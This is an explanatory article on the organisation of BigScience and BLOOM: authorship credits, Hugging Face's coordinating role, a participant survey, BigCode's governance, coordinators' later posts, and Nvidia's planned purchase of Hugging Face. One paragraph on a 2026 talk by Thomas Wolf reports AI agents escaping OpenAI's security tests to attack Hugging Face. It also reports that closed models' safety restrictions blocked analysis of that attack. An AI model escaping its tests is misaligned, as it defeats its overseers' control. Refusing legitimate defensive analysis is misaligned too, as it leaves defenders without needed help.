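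Other companies' contributions are less clear. The acknowledgements list 38 people at thirteen firms, from Airbus and Renault to Ubisoft, but only three of those people are also authors: Julien Launay of LightOn, Matthias Gallé of Naver Labs Europe and Thomas Scialom of ReciTAL. The other 35 may have helped with the grant application or given advice. The acknowledgements combine "support and financing" with participants' affiliations in a single list, so a listed company may not have paid for anything.

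Hugging Face stored the project's data throughout and supplied computing power for development and for part of the training of the smaller BLOOM models. The cloud company CoreWeave and the collective EleutherAI donated computing power for many of the evaluations. Hugging Face also employed at least eleven of the 35 major contributors, including Wolf, Sanh, Jernite, Le Scao and Bekman. The author list gives no affiliations, so the true number may be higher.

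### Why BigScience had no legal entity

The organisers discussed several times whether BigScience should become a legal entity, which could have raised money and hired staff. They decided against it, partly because setting one up would have taken too long for a project that had access to a supercomputer for a fixed period.

Akiki and colleagues write that BigScience was easy to join because it was informal, especially for people in industry. An engineer at a software company could take part as an individual without much oversight from her employer. In a formal consortium, she might have needed approval from several levels of management, which the organisers feared would dampen enthusiasm.

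But some companies have legal departments with a strong say in what employees do. These companies found it harder to take part because there was no organisation to sign an agreement with. The informal structure therefore suited people whose employers were relaxed about outside projects, but it may have excluded others who were just as interested.

It also left BigScience with no money to pay contributors or cover non-computing expenses such as fees for licensed text. People took part because they believed in the project or expected some later benefit. Akiki and colleagues mention visibility, job opportunities, training, contacts and the chance to co-author what the project produced. All of these are worth more to someone who already has an income. A doctoral student with a stipend could spend a year on unpaid work more easily than a freelance translator who knew a rare language.

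Volunteers also had other deadlines. If, for example, the only volunteer who could check the Yoruba text had exams to mark in December, BigScience could not offer her a contract to check it sooner or hire someone else.

BigScience relied on Hugging Face for some of the functions of a legal entity. The company filed the grant application in its own name, hosted the discussions and employed the staff who kept the project on schedule. This was quicker than founding an organisation, but it made an informal community dependent on a company that its members didn't control.

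### How *BLOOM* credits its authors

Many participants received authorship credit rather than pay. The 2022 version of the *BLOOM* paper has "BigScience Workshop" under the title, followed by several pages of individual names. The 2024 journal version has only the collective name at the front, and the individual names come after more than forty pages of text. It also has the notice "©2024 BigScience Workshop", although the workshop was not a legal entity.

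The authors are grouped by the kind of work they did, and many appear in more than one group. Le Scao, for instance, is in seven. The counts below come from the 2022 version.

| Category | Names | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Major contributors | 35 | Indispensable to BLOOM, or more than 20% of their time on BigScience |
| Dataset | about 110 | Finding, organising or processing data |
| Tokenization | 18 | Building the tokenizer |
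| Prompt engineering | 55 | Writing, editing or reviewing prompts |
| Architecture and objective | 22 | Running experiments on the model's design |
| Engineering | 28 | Code and infrastructure for training |
| Evaluation and interpretability | about 70 | Helping to evaluate the model |
| Broader impacts | about 100 | Charter, licence, model card, privacy, social impact or carbon footprint |
| Applications | about 100 | Membership of a group on applications |
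| Organization | 11 | Coordinating the project or writing the retrospective |

Most categories also include people who wrote related papers, so a name doesn't always mean that the person worked directly on BLOOM. Within each category, names are in alphabetical order by first name, except that the major contributors are in random order after Le Scao, and Wolf comes last under "Organization". In many scientific fields the first author did the most work and the last one led the team, so the placement of Le Scao and Wolf probably indicates those roles, which alphabetical order doesn't show.

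Unlike a single list of 390 names, this system separates people who built the tokenizer from people who ran the evaluations, and it shows work on ethics and data alongside engineering. But it doesn't show how much each person did, except by distinguishing the 35 from everyone else. People could qualify for that group under either of two criteria, and the paper doesn't list which one each person met. A researcher who spent exactly 20 per cent of their time on BigScience, or one day in a five-day week, would not qualify by time alone.

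The broader-impacts category is supposed to include the people who wrote the licence, and it lists Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis. Jenny Lee, who wrote with them about developing the licence, is not listed as an author in any category. She may have had a smaller part in drafting it than the other three, although an omission from such a long list could also be a mistake.

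### Hugging Face's staff and the deadlines

When the search for consensus put a deadline at risk, Hugging Face often stepped in with its own resources. Akiki and colleagues consider it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without this help.

The organisers don't describe individual cases, so it is unclear whether the company's staff usually carried out what a group had already decided or made the decision themselves. For example, an employee who programmed a filter for Bengali web pages would be helping the group if its members had agreed on the filter but had no time to write it. If they still disagreed about what the filter should remove, the employee would have to choose, and a decision by the company's paid staff would replace the group's consensus. Both probably happened, since it is hard to write such a program without settling some details.

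Two Hugging Face employees worked on the project as technical program managers, one full-time and the other part-time. Akiki and colleagues don't name them. Suzana Ilić was almost certainly one of them, because an article in the series published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives her that title at Hugging Face and describes her as co-leading BigScience's organisation. The other manager's name is unknown, as is whether Ilić worked full-time.

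Their work was difficult partly because the organisers had kept the project's goals flexible. People from different fields could change what a group was trying to do, which gave them influence but made it hard to plan when the group would finish. The organisers also hadn't known at the start how many people would join, or with what expertise. Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that future projects invest in program managers early, and hope that those projects will work out beforehand which tasks depend on the results of other tasks.

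This advice is fairly convincing because the authors conceded that their project had relied on paid coordinators, even though they wanted to show that an open, volunteer-based project could build a large language model. However, four of the seven, including Ilić, worked for Hugging Face at some point, so they had reasons to think well of the company's program managers.

### The closing survey

At the end of the project, the organisers surveyed participants about their background, their experience and what should change, using both demographic and open questions. Akiki and colleagues summarise the answers but don't publish the questionnaire or the individual scores.

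The 24 respondents rated communication within their working groups very positively and communication between groups much lower. They thought the project had achieved almost all its goals, though not perfectly, and liked its openness. Most had joined without explicit pay, either to learn or because they believed in the aims. They often asked for more funding and the chance to join earlier. There were also complaints about the dominance of English and requests for more steering.

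The complaint about late joining fits the way the project grew. A researcher who arrived in early 2022 would have found thirty groups, each with its own Slack channel and documents, and discussions that referred to decisions from the previous summer. The request for more steering also matches the organisers' conclusion about program managers, but the organisers had read the answers before writing their advice, so the two are not independent evidence.

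Nobody ruled out joining a follow-up project, and almost 70 per cent said they would take part, which presumably means 16 of the 24. Even if the 24 had been a random sample, this would be a very imprecise estimate for the whole community. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error gives:

0.67 ± 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.67 ± 0.19

The true share could therefore be anywhere between about 48 and 86 per cent. The sample was also not random, because people who had enjoyed the project and stayed until the end were more likely to answer than those who had given up in the first autumn. The survey therefore probably makes BigScience look more popular than it was, which makes the complaints more credible than the praise. If the people who replied found it hard to follow the other groups, those who drifted away are unlikely to have found it easier.

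### Studies by other researchers

*Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a separate account from the same period, but it is only partly independent. It compares BigScience with The Turing Way, a project on better ways of doing research, and with a Mozilla Festival working group on trustworthy AI. Jennifer Ding was the lead author, but her co-authors included Akiki and Jernite, who had also written the organisers' retrospective. Both papers were presented at the same NeurIPS workshop in 2022, the retrospective as a talk and the comparison as a poster.

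Ding and colleagues interviewed community leaders about how people find, join and contribute to such projects. They discuss "lurking", or following a community without visibly contributing. This is a more generous way to see the roughly 835 people who registered with BigScience but left no traceable contribution, some of whom may have learned a good deal from the documents and discussions. They also report that Hugging Face hired people for some leadership roles, which supports the organisers' admission that volunteers did not run the project alone.

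Linåker and colleagues are less closely connected to BigScience, though one of the four authors works at Hugging Face and another is Ding. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. They write that most such projects develop a model first and invite others to work with it after release. They describe BigScience, EleutherAI and the newer project Marin as exceptions in which a community took part from the early stages.

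Linåker and colleagues call these projects "grassroots", but also point out that Hugging Face coordinated BigScience and that the French state subsidised its computing. The label fits BigScience only in part, because the groups that catalogued text or wrote prompts were open to many people, but a few engineers with accounts on Jean Zay trained the model. The researchers conclude more generally that openness differs between a project's data, software, computing and other parts, and between stages of the work, which describes BigScience better than the label does.

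BigScience and EleutherAI have cited transparency, academic freedom and public benefit as their motives, but Linåker and colleagues consider such statements largely anecdotal evidence of why people join. Research on open-source software has found that motives vary with whether people are paid and where they live. BigScience's survey is too small to show whether its participants' motives varied in the same way, so the organisers' account of why people joined is plausible but mostly untested.

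Some of these questions would be easier to answer for Marin, whose developers propose and review changes publicly on GitHub, leaving a record of who suggested what and who objected. BigScience's programmers did this too, but much of the project's work was in conversations about data, ethics and organisation on Slack and in video calls.

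## 2022 to 2026: successor projects and the organisers' later work

BigScience has no official end date. Akiki and colleagues suggest the closing workshop on 27 May 2022, but some working groups continued after it to finish their work or discuss new ideas, and BLOOM came out in July. By the end of that year, the project had led to at least 16 papers besides those on ROOTS and BLOOM.

BigScience had also led to new projects. One was a consortium working on models that handle both speech and text, with European Commission money that gave it the budget BigScience lacked. Another was BigLAM, whose name refers to libraries, archives and museums. It was probably more a continuation of BigScience than a separate organisation, because it kept its code in BigScience's GitHub account and its subject was close to that of the historical-text group. The third, BigCode, built models for writing computer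 code. It was the largest of the projects with a detailed record, and it shows which parts of BigScience's organisation Hugging Face thought worth repeating.

### BigCode's leaders and committees

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries et al., 2023) traces BigCode to a conversation in Utrecht. Harm de Vries, who worked for the research arm of the American business-software company ServiceNow, admired BigScience and proposed to Thomas Wolf that their two companies lead a similar collaboration on code. They announced it on 26 September 2022, about two months after BLOOM's release.

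ServiceNow and Hugging Face signed a research agreement before inviting anyone else to join BigCode. BigScience never had a written agreement of this kind. BigCode was still a collaboration between two companies, not a legal entity.

A steering committee ran the project. De Vries led it jointly with Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, and a core team of six, including Wolf and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, supported them. Four of these eight people worked for ServiceNow and four for Hugging Face. Yacine Jernite joined the core team later.

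BigScience's "steering committee" had been a body of about 260 advisers without a vote. BigCode's committee set the research strategy, supervised the working groups and had to approve any new ones. If a group could not agree, its leader arranged a discussion, and the committee could break a tie as a last resort. In BigScience, participants in a few disputes had asked one of the core organisers to decide. BigCode's rule gave the companies more formal power, but participants knew in advance who would make the final decision.

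BigCode's conditions for joining were much the same as BigScience's. Applicants needed a professional research background and time to spare, and could join any group that interested them. By May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants, from 62 countries according to Hughes and colleagues. The United States had 222, far ahead of India with 60. As with BigScience's 1,200 registrations, the total may include people who did very little. Some were guest experts who had joined the chat channels for a particular discussion and never formally applied.

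### Who did BigCode's work

Hughes and colleagues estimate that the two companies' employees put in the equivalent of six full-time jobs over the whole project, and that volunteers contributed at least as much. This is a rough estimate by people who mostly worked for the companies. Akiki and colleagues give no comparable figure for BigScience, so readers can't tell how much of that project's labour came from Hugging Face.

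Hugging Face also spent $39,000 on crowd workers to label data for BigCode, apparently to mark private information in code. BigScience had relied on volunteers for such tasks, and its privacy group had run out of time.

The biggest change was in the computing. Hugging Face trained StarCoder, BigCode's main model of 2023, on a company cluster of 512 A100 GPUs, more than the 384 that BLOOM had used on Jean Zay. The company seems to have rented the cluster, since the emissions estimate uses figures for an Amazon data centre. It no longer needed a public grant to train a large model, and BigCode didn't have to put people through French background checks or fit its schedule around a public machine. BigCode also had no equivalent of BigScience's Public Infrastructure Steering Committee, so no public body could veto what the companies did.

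StarCoder was a much smaller model trained on much more text. Its base version had 15.5 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens. By the approximation that BigScience had used to plan BLOOM, this took:

C = 6 × 15.5 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 9.3 × 10²² operations

Training StarCoder took about a quarter of the 3.9 × 10²³ floating-point operations used for BLOOM. The model had about 65 training tokens per parameter, compared with two for BLOOM. De Vries argued in April 2023 that developers could go further in training smaller models on more text. Such a model can take more compute to train than a larger one of equal ability, but it takes less each time it is used. On a range of programming tests, the StarCoder models matched or beat the version of OpenAI's Codex that BigCode had set out to equal.

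### Consent in BigCode's training data

ServiceNow gathered The Stack, BigCode's collection of source code, over several months before the project officially began. BigCode had no equivalent of BigScience's hackathons, where volunteers had suggested sources for their own languages. This approach was quicker, but one company had made the basic choices about the data before the community existed.

BigCode gave outsiders more influence over what stayed in its code collection. It published a tool called "Am I in The Stack" that programmers could use to check whether the collection included their work, and a procedure for having it removed. It also restricted the main collection to code under permissive licences, which let others reuse code with few conditions. Because of a software bug, ROOTS had taken its GitHub code only from files under the much stricter GPL.

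Programmers can ask BigCode to remove their code from The Stack, and the next version omits it. Everyone who downloads the collection must agree to replace old copies with the latest usable version, so the removed code should gradually disappear from other people's copies too. BigScience's data governance group had designed a similar rule for its planned network of data hosts, and BigCode was able to put it into practice.

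Programmers can't opt out of The Stack if they have never heard of it, and opting out doesn't change a model that has already been trained. StarCoder's training data left out the work of people who had asked to be excluded by February 2023, but later requests had no effect on that model.

BigCode documented these arrangements in its governance card so that other projects could copy them. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the paper on BigCode's next generation of models and data, again presents the card as an example for others. BigScience's rules are harder to reuse because they are scattered across planning documents, a charter and a retrospective.

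### Where the coordinators went

Wolf is still at Hugging Face. SXSW London's *Thomas Wolf*, a 2025 speaker profile, lists him as co-founder and chief science officer, the title he held during BigScience. In November 2026 he spoke at Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki, about an attack on the company that July, in which AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's security tests. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report on the talk, he said that safety restrictions had stopped Hugging Face from using closed models to analyse the attack. The company turned to an open model, which it could adapt and run on its own machines. BigScience had mostly defended open models as a subject for research, but Wolf now had a practical argument for them from his own company. He also acknowledged that openness can help attackers.

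Sasha Luccioni, who co-chaired BigScience's carbon footprint group according to her website, has continued to work on that subject. An October 2025 copy of the site still listed Hugging Face as her employer. By September 2026 she was co-founder and chief scientific officer of the Sustainable AI Group, according to Maui News' *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI* (2026).

The evidence of other coordinators' affiliations is older. Sanh's GitHub profile described him as a Hugging Face scientist in May 2024. The table gives each person's affiliation as of the date shown, and those from 2022 and 2023 may well have changed since.

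| Coordinator | Affiliation | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Wolf | Hugging Face | November 2026 | ETN |
| Sasha Luccioni | Sustainable AI Group | September 2026 | Maui News |
| Victor Sanh | Hugging Face | May 2024 | Sanh's GitHub profile |
| Yacine Jernite | Hugging Face | December 2023 | Hughes and colleagues |
| Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis | Hugging Face | December 2023 | Hughes and colleagues |
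| Giada Pistilli | Hugging Face | 2023 | Pistilli and colleagues |
| Matthias Gallé | Cohere | December 2022 | Akiki and colleagues |
| Suzana Ilić | MLT | December 2022 | Akiki and colleagues |
| Teven Le Scao | Hugging Face | 2022 | Le Scao and colleagues |
| Julien Launay | LightOn | 2022 | *BLOOM* |
| Angela Fan | Synalp research team | 2022 or later | HAL's entry for *BLOOM* |
| Danish Contractor | IBM | 2022 or earlier | Contractor and colleagues |

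Meg Mitchell, who helped lead the data governance group, is missing because BigScience's list of chairs gives no employer for her.

Hugging Face's continuing role is clearer than these individual careers. Wolf, Jernite and Muñoz Ferrandis, who had worked on BigScience's general direction, data and licence, all joined BigCode's core team. Much of the experience of running BigScience therefore stayed at Hugging Face, which had coordinated it.

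### Who keeps BLOOM

BigScience had no institution of its own to look after its results, so they stayed with the companies whose services it had used. Hugging Face hosts BLOOM's weights and the parts of ROOTS that the organisers released. The code is on GitHub, and the working documents are in a Google Drive folder. Most of the discussion took place in Hugging Face's Slack account, so the company presumably controls whatever remains.

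On 3 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. He said the site held more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, but did not mention BLOOM.

The purchase had not closed by 4 December 2026. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected date, and two things have happened since that could have affected it:

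- The US Justice Department is examining the deal. On 28 October Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote that officials were asking whether Nvidia would gain control of a key distribution point for AI.
- Huang resigned on 12 November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* quoted Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as promising to keep fighting for open-source AI whoever led Nvidia.

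According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), Nvidia's board soon reinstated Huang, who returned to work on 1 December. Delangue said the deal was still on course, although it needs regulators' approval. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining its employees.

The sale should matter little for BLOOM's weights. The licence is irrevocable, and anyone with enough disk space can keep a copy and pass it on, subject to the restrictions on use. If Nvidia removed the model from the site, people could publish it elsewhere, but users would lose a convenient and trusted place to find it, along with its model card and discussions.

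The 275 ROOTS datasets that the organisers withheld are at greater risk from the sale, because Hugging Face stored them and the public can't make backup copies. A newspaper or archive that trusted a research workshop with its text could now find it in the hands of a subsidiary of the world's leading AI chip maker. Any agreement on how the text may be used should remain in force after the sale, but BigScience has no legal entity that could check whether the new owner respects it.

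The sale could also affect who enforces the licence, because Hugging Face is best placed to act against misuse. Nvidia would have the final say on removing models, and it sells chips to many of the people who might break the terms. Huang's promise of openness suggests that Nvidia would leave such decisions to Hugging Face's staff, but he made it in a blog post, and BigScience's participants have no obvious way to hold him to it.

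### Olala and the later use of Jean Zay

French public computing has continued to support open language models since BLOOM. In November 2026 the French cloud company OVHcloud released Olala mini 7A1B, a model with 7 billion parameters. ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* reports that the company trained it on three European supercomputers: Jean Zay, Jupiter in Germany and MeluXina in Luxembourg.

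In 2021 ActuIA had named OVHcloud as a contributor to BigScience, and the organisers had considered renting its machines for their larger experiments. OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, now gave a reason similar to the organisers' for building a model. He said the company needed models for itself and its customers, and could not simply rely on certain laboratories being generous enough to keep releasing theirs.

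His solution, however, was for OVHcloud to develop Olala as a commercial product. The Brussels Times reports that the company plans to sell programming tools based on Olala and wants to reach 100 million users. OVHcloud is profitable and does not intend to raise money from investors for the plan. Its closest competitors include Cohere, which Gallé had joined by the end of 2022, and the French company Mistral.

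| | BLOOM (2022) | StarCoder (2023) | Olala mini (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Volunteer chairs, coordinated by Hugging Face | Committee led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face | OVHcloud |
| Funding | Public computing grant, with staff from Hugging Face and other employers | The two companies | OVHcloud's own money, with use of public supercomputers |
| Participation | More than 1,200 people registered | 675 participants | Company project |
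| Parameters | 176 billion | 15.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Licence | RAIL, with forbidden uses | OpenRAIL, with forbidden uses | Apache 2.0, without forbidden uses |

Olala's licence is more open than BLOOM's, but its development was much less open. OVHcloud said it would publish the weights, technical specifications and the documents required by the European Union's AI Act. Users can therefore adapt the model for almost any purpose, but unlike BigScience volunteers, they could not help choose its languages or training text.

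ITPro and The Brussels Times don't explain how OVHcloud got its time on the three machines. OVHcloud may have applied to GENCI as a company for time on Jean Zay, as Hugging Face had done for BigScience. If so, a developer can get the French state's support for a model without inviting the public to help make it. BigScience's founders had cited openness and inclusion in their case for the grant, but these were more their own aims than conditions of using the machine.

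### BLOOM beside current open models

BLOOM is no longer a strong choice for most practical work. In 2022 it was already less accurate in English than several other models, and developers have since made smaller models much more capable. ITPro reports that Olala mini can produce 50 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, without a GPU, whereas BLOOM in its original format needs at least five of the GPUs used to train it just to load. Qwant, a French search engine, already uses Olala, which reportedly cost it a third as much to run as the model it replaced.

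Popularity has shifted in the same direction. EconoTimes noted that Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached first place in Hugging Face's ranking of most-liked models on 16 September 2026. Its name suggests it has 27 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many as BLOOM. The ranking shows that developers who want an open model no longer need one of BLOOM's size, or one made by a public collaboration. It doesn't prove that Qwen is better at any particular task, because likes measure enthusiasm rather than ability.

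Researchers still have reason to use BLOOM because they can study it alongside an unusually detailed account of its training text, the experiments behind its design and the arguments about its release. For example, someone studying how a model learned a language from very little text can look up exactly how much Yoruba or Tumbuka there was in ROOTS. A newer model may write better Yoruba, but outsiders cannot trace where that ability came from unless its developer has published similar records.
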